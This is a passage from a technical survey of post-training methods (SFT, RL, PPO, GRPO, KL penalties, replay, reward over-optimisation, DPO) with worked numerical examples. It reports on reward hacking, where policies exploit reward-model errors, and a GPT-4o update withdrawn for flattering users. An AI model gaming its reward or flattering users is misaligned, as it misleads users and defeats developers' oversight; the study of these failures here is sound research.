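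Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more language models in *Retaining by Doing*, first released a month after *RL's Razor*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a much larger Llama model. The table gives percentage-point changes for the two largest models they trained. A negative drop means the other abilities improved.

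| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop on other tasks | RL: gain | RL: drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

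The other tasks included two safety tests, so part of what SFT can erode is a model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

To test whether RL's usual KL penalty explained the difference, the researchers removed it. They got nearly the same gains and drops, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also tried an older RL method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare rewards within a group. It learned less but still forgot much less than SFT. These results left on-policy data as the remaining explanation.

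They then tested how recently the model's training answers have to be generated. In one version of SFT, the original model wrote answers once, and the researchers kept the correct ones. This still caused severe forgetting. In another version, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This model matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task and forgot little or nothing. Generating answers once per pass also takes less compute than generating them at every training step, as RL does.

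### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, mainly because it uses on-policy data, and that a model trained with RL can retain old abilities without an explicit KL penalty. They disagree about whether KL divergence predicts forgetting.

In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across all the models, methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks probably weakens it. Divergences run into the hundreds on Countdown but stay below 50 on the knowledge questions, so they may not be comparable across tasks. Comparisons within a task avoid this problem, but some of them still contradict the rule that a smaller divergence means less forgetting. For the two smallest models, the researchers compared SFT on the model's own initial answers with SFT on the larger model's answers. In four of the six cases, the version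 with the smaller divergence forgot more. RL always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

Given the oracle result, it is also surprising that training on the model's own initial answers failed, because correct answers sampled from the original model are in theory the closest possible targets. One likely reason is that the researchers trained repeatedly on at most five answers to each request. The model may have learned those particular answers too well and lost some of its original variety. Sampling fresh answers for each pass would reduce this problem.

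A large KL divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign that the model may have lost other abilities. Developers still need to test those abilities directly, because a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model has kept them.

### Later evidence

Two later studies support the role of on-policy data. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot models learned a series of tasks by RL with little forgetting, and replacing RL with SFT brought the forgetting back. However, removing any of the method's other components had the same effect.

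*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer to training on user feedback. Its teacher is the same model with extra information, like the teachers that learn from complaints and hints. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher only adjusted the token probabilities, the student learned a programming task with little forgetting. SFT on the teacher's successful answers taught the student less and made it forget more. An answer that a model rewrites after reading a complaint may therefore not be on-policy for a model that hasn't read the complaint.

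Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) challenge the KL explanation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. When they trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, RL preserved more of its earlier abilities than SFT, even though the RL model had the larger KL divergence from the original. They suggest looking inside the network instead, where about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that mattered in the original model still mattered after RL, compared with 52% after SFT.

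This result doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new one. They also started RL from a model that had already been through SFT, so RL and SFT didn't have the same starting point. Their result does show that a single KL figure can be misleading if a developer doesn't state which requests it covers.

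### Using the model's own answers

For a developer with feedback records, the most promising remedy is to have the current model answer the requests again, keep the answers that pass a check, and repeat this in each round of training. Checking the answers matters as much as who wrote them.

Some corrections contain facts or skills that the model would never produce by itself, so the developer has to train it on answers it didn't write. Edits probably cause less forgetting than complete rewrites, because when a user changes one sentence in a long reply, most of the target is still the model's own text.

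### Mixing in earlier data

Developers can also include examples of older tasks in the new training data, a method called replay. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each. They compared replaying the original answers with replaying answers that the latest model had written to the old requests, keeping only the best of these. The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were:

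| Training | Average change on earlier tasks (points) | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | −13.9 | 55.0 |
| With 1% replay, original answers | −4.3 | 62.6 |
| With 1% replay, model's own answers | −2.3 | 65.5 |
| With 10% replay, original answers | −1.4 | 66.1 |
| With 10% replay, model's own answers | −0.7 | 65.9 |
| With a KL term and no replay | −1.0 | 61.2 |

Even 1% replay removed most of the forgetting. Replaying the model's own answers instead of the original ones helped most when there was little replay, and at 10% the final scores were practically equal. The quality of the model's answers also mattered. When the researchers replayed its worst answers instead of its best, the change at 10% was −3.5, which is worse than with the original answers.

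The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose later training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers mixed part of that data with new examples written by the unmodified model, which they could direct towards the abilities they most wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning. A developer who starts from someone else's model may not have its earlier training data, but can still generate new examples this way if they can run the model.

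Replay mainly protects the abilities that the replayed examples cover. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, taught a Mistral model to label the sentiment of texts with codes. The model's accuracy on a small set of questions that it had previously answered perfectly fell to 5.4% without replay and was 97.8% with 10% replay. On two other sets, which also required the model to stop at the right point, it kept only 74% with replay. When the new task was to label sentiment in ordinary words, the model kept 99% on those two sets without replay and 90% with it. Developers should therefore test old abilities that the replayed examples don't cover.

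### Adapters and limits on each update

Adapters, such as the small set of added weights in LoRA, leave the main model frozen. The model can still forget with an adapter, as it did in the fall to 5.4%, because the added weights affect the answer to every request, including those about old tasks. But the developer can recover the original model exactly by removing the adapter.

Ma and colleagues also tried limiting each update so that, to a first approximation, it would not increase the loss on old examples. In one experiment, all 8,192 updates respected the limit, yet the Mistral model kept only about 4% of its old answers. The approximation can be inaccurate for a step of ordinary size, and small errors add up over many steps.

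The limit worked better when applied before the optimiser (the software that turns the gradient into a change of weights) rather than after. The model then finished at 97.8%, the same as with replay, but it had dropped to 30% after 16 of the 128 updates before recovering. A developer who releases frequent updates could easily release one of the bad versions if they had tested only the end of an earlier run.

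### Fewer steps and a KL term

Training for fewer steps or with a lower learning rate, which makes each step smaller, also reduces forgetting, but the model learns less. In *Retaining by Doing*, a learning rate ten times lower reduced the damage from SFT on the model's own initial answers, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes instead of two. This approach is therefore more useful for a small change of style than for teaching the model something difficult.

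The last row of the replay table shows SFT with an added KL term, which keeps the model close to a teacher copy of itself. With 1% replay or none, this produced the least forgetting, but the model did not learn to summarise meetings properly, scoring 27.8 compared with 59.2 after plain SFT. Summaries were very different from what the model wrote before, so this task required the most change, and the KL term limited that change.

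If I had to rank these remedies for user feedback, the evidence favours fresh answers from the current model together with a little replay.

### SFT before reinforcement learning

Many agent developers train with SFT first and then RL. RL needs some successes to learn from, and SFT can raise the agent's success rate enough to provide them. An agent that succeeds at 1% of its attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a task. At a success rate of 20%, the chance is 83%.

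UI-Mate follows this order. Its SFT stage uses verified trajectories from agents and repaired recordings of people to teach the model the format of its actions, where things are on the screen, and how common programs work. In the RL stage, the model attempts each task several times, and a program checks the final state. The model now learns from failed attempts too, except on tasks where every attempt has the same result.

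Failed attempts tend to take more steps than successful ones, which creates a bias. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 10 steps and another fails in 30. Subtracting the average reward across attempts, 0.5, gives each successful step +0.5 and each failed step −0.5, for totals of +5 and −15. The Tencent team averages over steps instead, which gives 10/40 = 0.25. Each successful step then gets +0.75 and each failed step −0.25, so the totals balance at +7.5 and −7.5.

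After both stages, the 27-billion-parameter version completed 41.0% of a set of long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the Qwen model it started from. On a test of Windows programs, its score rose from 47.1% to 66.2%. These tests involve operating a computer, so they don't show whether the model became worse at other kinds of tasks.

*PivotRL* (2026) reports scores for Nemotron 3 Super after SFT and after RL. The model solved 12.9% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, after SFT and 61.3% after RL. Its score on a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts rose from 13.0% to 25.0%. The RL stage also covered reasoning and chat, so practice on agent tasks may not account for the whole improvement.

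## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limit on change

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can learn from the answers that users rejected. Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, have the policy generate new answers, score them with the reward model, and update the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. However, the reward model only estimates what people want, and long training against it can reinforce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

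### InstructGPT

Most later work builds on the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages:

| Stage | Requests | Contractors' work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Wrote good answers | Starting policy |
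| Reward modelling | About 33,000 | Ranked four to nine answers to each request | Reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | None | Final policy |

Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, so the second stage produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The last stage needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. The main practical attraction of RLHF is that people judge a limited number of answers, and the reward model can then score as many more as the developer can generate.

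The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text, a form of replay.

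### The reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a request and an answer. To train it on choices between pairs, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a predicted choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If they are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 69%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. It is 0.37 if the person chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

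Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 69%. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The formula also doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference. A difference of 0.8 could mean that 69% of people strongly prefer the first answer and 31% strongly prefer the second, or that everyone finds the two nearly equal. For InstructGPT, contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in their training data and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. Much of the error reflects disagreement that no single score could capture.

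### PPO

Once answers have scores, an update rule determines how much to change the probability of each token. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced this method for simulated robots and video games.

PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the reward from the text written so far. For language models, the value function is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. The advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than predicted. PPO makes the tokens in the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative.

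Generating answers is expensive, so developers want to make several updates from each batch. But the policy changes with every update, and the batch soon stops representing what it would write. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

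The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.40, this gives:

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | Raising the probability further still pays |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | Raising it further gains nothing |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | The full penalty applies, so training lowers it |

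On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and at best 0.74 with a KL penalty between successive versions of the policy. With neither, the average was −0.39, because one robot ended up worse than a random policy.

Clipping limits how quickly the policy changes, but not how much it changes in total. In one of these tasks, the first update moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02. When updates keep moving the policy in the same direction, the divergence grows roughly with the square of their number, so ten such updates would bring it to about 2. Limiting the total change requires a fixed point of comparison, which the reference model provides.

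### GRPO

The value function takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when the only score comes at the end of an answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

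Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and a program gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The update uses the same clipping as PPO.

GRPO saves memory but needs many answers to each request. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model. With this training, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The training questions came from MATH and a similar benchmark.

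If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes. With groups of eight, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time would learn nothing from about 92% of its groups. When rewards are nearly equal, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates the differences. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a negligible difference in a judge model's scores can lead to a full-sized update. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, describes training without this division.

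### The KL-penalised objective

RLHF usually looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning. In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token costs β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

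The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. For a single request, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × ln Z

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

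J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results.

Take the owner who asked for a train "next Friday", and suppose that the reward model prefers a question to a guess:

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
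|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book 6 March | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Book 13 March | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| Ask which Friday | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 ≈ 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 ≈ 1.478. Dividing each by their total, 2.793, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 in the reference model to 1.35, at a KL divergence of 0.32. Lowering β to 0.25 adds another 0.62 but raises the divergence to 1.47, so later gains in reward require more divergence than early ones.

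Only the ratio of reward to β matters in the formula, so multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as dividing β by four. Developers who copy a value of β from another project therefore also need to know the scale of that project's rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an answer the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. An agent that never asks questions therefore has to learn to ask them some other way, for example from demonstrations.

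The limit also resets if each update uses the latest model as its reference. Four rounds of training at β = 1 against the same reward produce the distribution in the last column if each round reaches its optimum. If a developer updates a global model this way every week, the model could end up far from the original even if every update is small.

In practice, training usually stops well short of the optimum. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. At that setting, the formula would multiply an answer's odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, for each extra point of reward. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figure, but with such a small β, the learning rate and the number of updates probably limit the model's change as much as the penalty does.

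### Reward over-optimisation

The formula assumes that a higher reward means a better answer. Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers. The reward can therefore keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

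For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve was d × (a − b × d). With made-up constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, this score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4. At d = 4, a divergence of 16, it is back to zero.

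Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy reward models barely did better than chance. Making the policy larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. A safe divergence for one method is not safe for another, because reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score.

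*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train on preference pairs without a reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much change a given amount of preference data can justify. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve, that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

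√( min(ln M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further movement brings no reliable gain, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. Doubling the data raises ln M by only 0.69. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%.

They tested this by training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With clean labels, the curve explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the general slowdown is better established than its exact form. The labels again came from a model, and the researchers reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a policy. Still, developers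 have a reason to allow only small changes when they have little feedback, and to expect limited benefit from collecting much more of the same kind.

### What the KL penalty prevents

The penalty discourages the policy from writing things the reference model would almost never write, including the strange, repetitive or unreadable answers that can get high scores from a faulty reward model. It can also preserve variety. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), β fell in steps from 0.005 to zero as a model learned to write database queries. The model's accuracy was about 2% better than with no penalty, and its answers stayed varied for about twice as long, which gave it more to learn from.

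But the penalty doesn't correct the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The KL penalty also protects only weakly against narrowing. The divergence in the objective weights each answer by how often the trained policy gives it, so an answer that has disappeared adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the train example, an agent that always asked which Friday would have a penalty of only β × ln(1 / 0.2) ≈ 1.61β, although it could no longer book a ticket without asking. Shenfeld and colleagues used the reverse order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to predict forgetting. In the β = 0.25 column, this divergence is 3.62, compared with 1.47 for the one in the objective. For an agent that always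 asks, it is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) found this weakness in real training. Models collapsed onto a few shortcuts that the reference model already used occasionally, and a very strong penalty (β = 1) discouraged all change.

A KL penalty can't preserve abilities that the reference model lacks. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared KL penalties with replaying the model's own successful attempts. In mathematics, where the starting model still had much to learn, the penalties reduced the model's gains, and it still lost more of its abilities than with replay. In programming, the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems within 64 tries. The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability, but the model improved much less.

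The penalty also does not protect minority preferences. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, tested this with a model that had only two possible answers. The model initially gave the first answer 77% of the time, while two-thirds of the simulated population preferred that answer. Training with little penalty pushed the first answer's share towards 100%. A strong penalty held it near 77%, and no setting brought it down to two-thirds. The majority's answer has the higher reward, so under the formula for the optimum, every value of β raises that answer's probability above its starting point.

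One alternative is to periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this worked better than a fixed β or one that declined during training. The policy stayed near regions where the reward model had been accurate. But a moving reference no longer limits the total change from the original model, so developers who use this method need to measure that change separately.

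### Whether recent recipes keep it

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is divided. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large general-purpose model, keeps the KL term and corrects an error in how GRPO estimates it. It reports that different subjects benefit from different strengths of the KL term. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* still uses β = 0.04 for mathematics and code.

Other papers drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β, the penalty's weight, to zero for a model that reasons with software tools, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty for mathematics with tools. *Aryabhata 2* omits it because the two graphics processors used for training didn't have enough memory for both the policy and a reference model.

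Dropping the KL penalty is more defensible when a program checks the answer, as in mathematics, because the policy then has fewer errors in the reward to exploit. *Retaining by Doing* also found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of its experiments. I would keep it for a reward model trained on users' ratings or complaints, since the errors are larger and using a reference model as a safeguard takes few extra resources. Developers who remove the penalty still need another way to stabilize each update. In small experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end and there was no KL term. The KL term in those experiments measured change from a recent version of the policy, so it limited how fast the policy changed, as clipping does.

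### Combining several rewards

A phone agent's developer may have a reward model trained on people's preferences, a program that checks the final result, and a judge model that scores each step. Reinforcement learning needs these combined into one reward. Suppose two attempts at the train booking receive the following scores:

| | Right ticket, curt message | Wrong ticket, charming message |
|---|---|---|
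| Preference score | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Program check | 1 | 0 |
| Average step score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Simple sum | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Preference score × program check | −1.0 | 0 |
| Sum of standardised scores | 1.25 | −1.0 |

The simple sum gives the wrong ticket a higher score. All three scores have the same weight, but preference scores vary by several points while the check can vary by only one, so the preference score decides the result. Multiplying by the check is meant to give failures a score of zero, but here the wrong ticket still ranks higher, because its zero is above the correct ticket's −1. Multiplication works only if the other scores can't be negative.

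The last row is calculated by subtracting each score's average over many attempts and dividing by that score's standard deviation. Here the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the standard deviations are 2, 0.5 and 0.1. The right ticket now gets the highest score. Developers can then choose weights that reflect how much each score should matter, and check that no amount of charm can make up for a wrong ticket.

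GRPO's standardisation doesn't solve this problem, because it rescales the total only after the scores are added. It can also change which score matters from one request to the next. If all the attempts at a task book the right ticket, the check gives them the same score and cancels out, so GRPO enlarges any small differences in style.

Whether rewards are added or multiplied also affects what a model can learn early in training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model earned one reward for a correct answer plus a weighted reward for the right format. A wrong answer in the right format still earned something, so the model could learn the format before it could solve the problems. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the two rewards, so a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing, but the model also gets no signal when every answer is wrong.

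*DeepSeekMath* standardises step scores within a group, then gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards, because an early step affects everything after it. If three steps have standardised scores of 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, their advantages are −0.5, −1.0 and 0.5. The reasonable first step gets a negative advantage because it led to a bad second one. R1's developers did not use a learned step scorer, partly because the policy could exploit its errors, but step verdicts did help Duan and colleagues' phone agent.

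Agent developers mask text the policy didn't write, as in supervised fine-tuning. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) excludes search results and other tool output from both the reward term and the KL term.

The weights given to different rewards can cause problems even when each reward is reasonable by itself. In 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update because it flattered users.

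Preference reward models are still useful for open-ended requests because, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes, no program can verify the answers. When a program can check an answer, the developer should rely on that check first.

### A cloud–edge pipeline for tool calls

*Optimizing NetGPT via Routing-Based Synergy and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies most of these methods to a local and a global model that share work. A seven-billion-parameter local model at the edge of the network proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name, its settings and a short reason. A small reward model scores the proposal. If the score is high enough, the system carries out the call locally. Otherwise, it queries the global model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in the cloud.

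The required score was about 4.54 on a good connection and 3.59 on a bad one, because help from the cloud takes longer over a slow link. The same score is also the reward for training the local model, so the feedback here trains that model and not the global one.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model without human preferences. They had GPT-4o generate the tasks and used 2,000 pairs of answers, normally marking the cloud model's answer as better than the local model's. In one pair, the local model had ignored a request for a particular kind of neural network, so it was fair to mark its answer as worse. But the reward model can only learn to prefer answers like the cloud model's, including its mistakes.

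Three methods stabilise the training. PPO's clipping limits each update, and a KL penalty penalises change from the previous version of the policy, but neither limits the total change. So after a set number of PPO updates, the system adds a short round of supervised fine-tuning towards a frozen copy of the original local model. This fine-tuning penalises the policy for dropping anything the frozen copy does, which the ordinary KL penalty does only weakly. Its main purpose is to keep tool calls in the correct format, since a single misplaced field can make a call fail.

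In simulations, the reward rose steadily with the anchor and varied less than without it. The local model sent a falling share of its work to the cloud, and after training, the system achieved better quality for the same cost.

The falling share is weak evidence of improvement, because the score used to decide whether to use the cloud is also the reward. A local model that had learned to exploit the reward model would also earn rising rewards and use the cloud less. The quality measurements are more informative because they come from a separate, frozen evaluation model. But Chen and colleagues trained that model on data similar to the reward model's, so the two may share some errors. A program that ran the tool calls and checked their results would be a better test.

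## Direct preference optimisation

In RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices, then use it to train the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on those choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a single loss on preference pairs can replace both stages. The developer needs the pairs, the policy and a frozen reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, so DPO takes less compute and is easier to run than PPO.

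### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, π\*, whose formula gives the reward as

r(y) = β × ln( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two rewards. Let y_w be the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser). Both answer the same request, so both rewards contain the same β × ln Z, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

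r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β × [ ln( π\*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π\*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ]

The best policy is still unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in its place. The right-hand side then becomes the margin, m:

m = β × [ ln( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ]

Under Bradley–Terry, the predicted chance that a person prefers y_w is σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). As with a reward model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice:

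L = −ln σ(m)

The policy now also serves as a reward model, with β × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) as its score for an answer y. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any Bradley–Terry reward can be written in this form after adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a request. Adding this constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

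| Change in log-probability, chosen answer | Change in log-probability, rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the second row, training has worked as intended. In the third, the chosen answer has become about 55 times less likely, but the likelihood of the rejected one has fallen even further. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the gap between the two changes.

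The gradient shows how each pair changes the policy:

∇L = −β × σ(−m) × [ ∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's scores currently give to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.38 when the margin reaches 0.5, but it is 0.88 for a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −2. Pairs the policy already ranks correctly therefore count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

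### How β and the reference model limit change

The DPO loss limits how far the policy moves from the reference model through β, which converts changes in log-probability into a margin, rather than through a separate penalty. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and seven prefer the first. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 70%, which requires a margin of 0.85. The gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability must then reach 8.5 if β = 0.1, but only 1.7 if β = 0.5. A higher β therefore lets the policy match people's choices with less change, and going further would raise the loss.

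Feedback records seldom contain many opinions on the same pair of answers. When there is only one, the chosen answer has won every comparison, and the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. How far the margin grows then depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training. A variant called IPO uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, so the margin can't grow without end.

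DPO also applies its limit only to the answers in the dataset. The penalty in RLHF is calculated on answers that the policy has just written, so it can reflect unusual new behaviour. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss follows equally well from a version of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. If an answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy under that version gives every answer in the data, chosen ones included, at most 37% of its original probability.

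### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Researchers call this fall in the probability of chosen answers likelihood displacement. Since probabilities add up to one, whatever the chosen and rejected answers lose has to go to other answers. In the train example, suppose that the owner prefers a question to a booking for 6 March:

| Response | Reference model | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
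| Ask which Friday (chosen) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Book 6 March (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Book 13 March (not in the pair) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Both results have the same loss. The second agent almost never asks and nearly always books a date that nobody has compared with anything.

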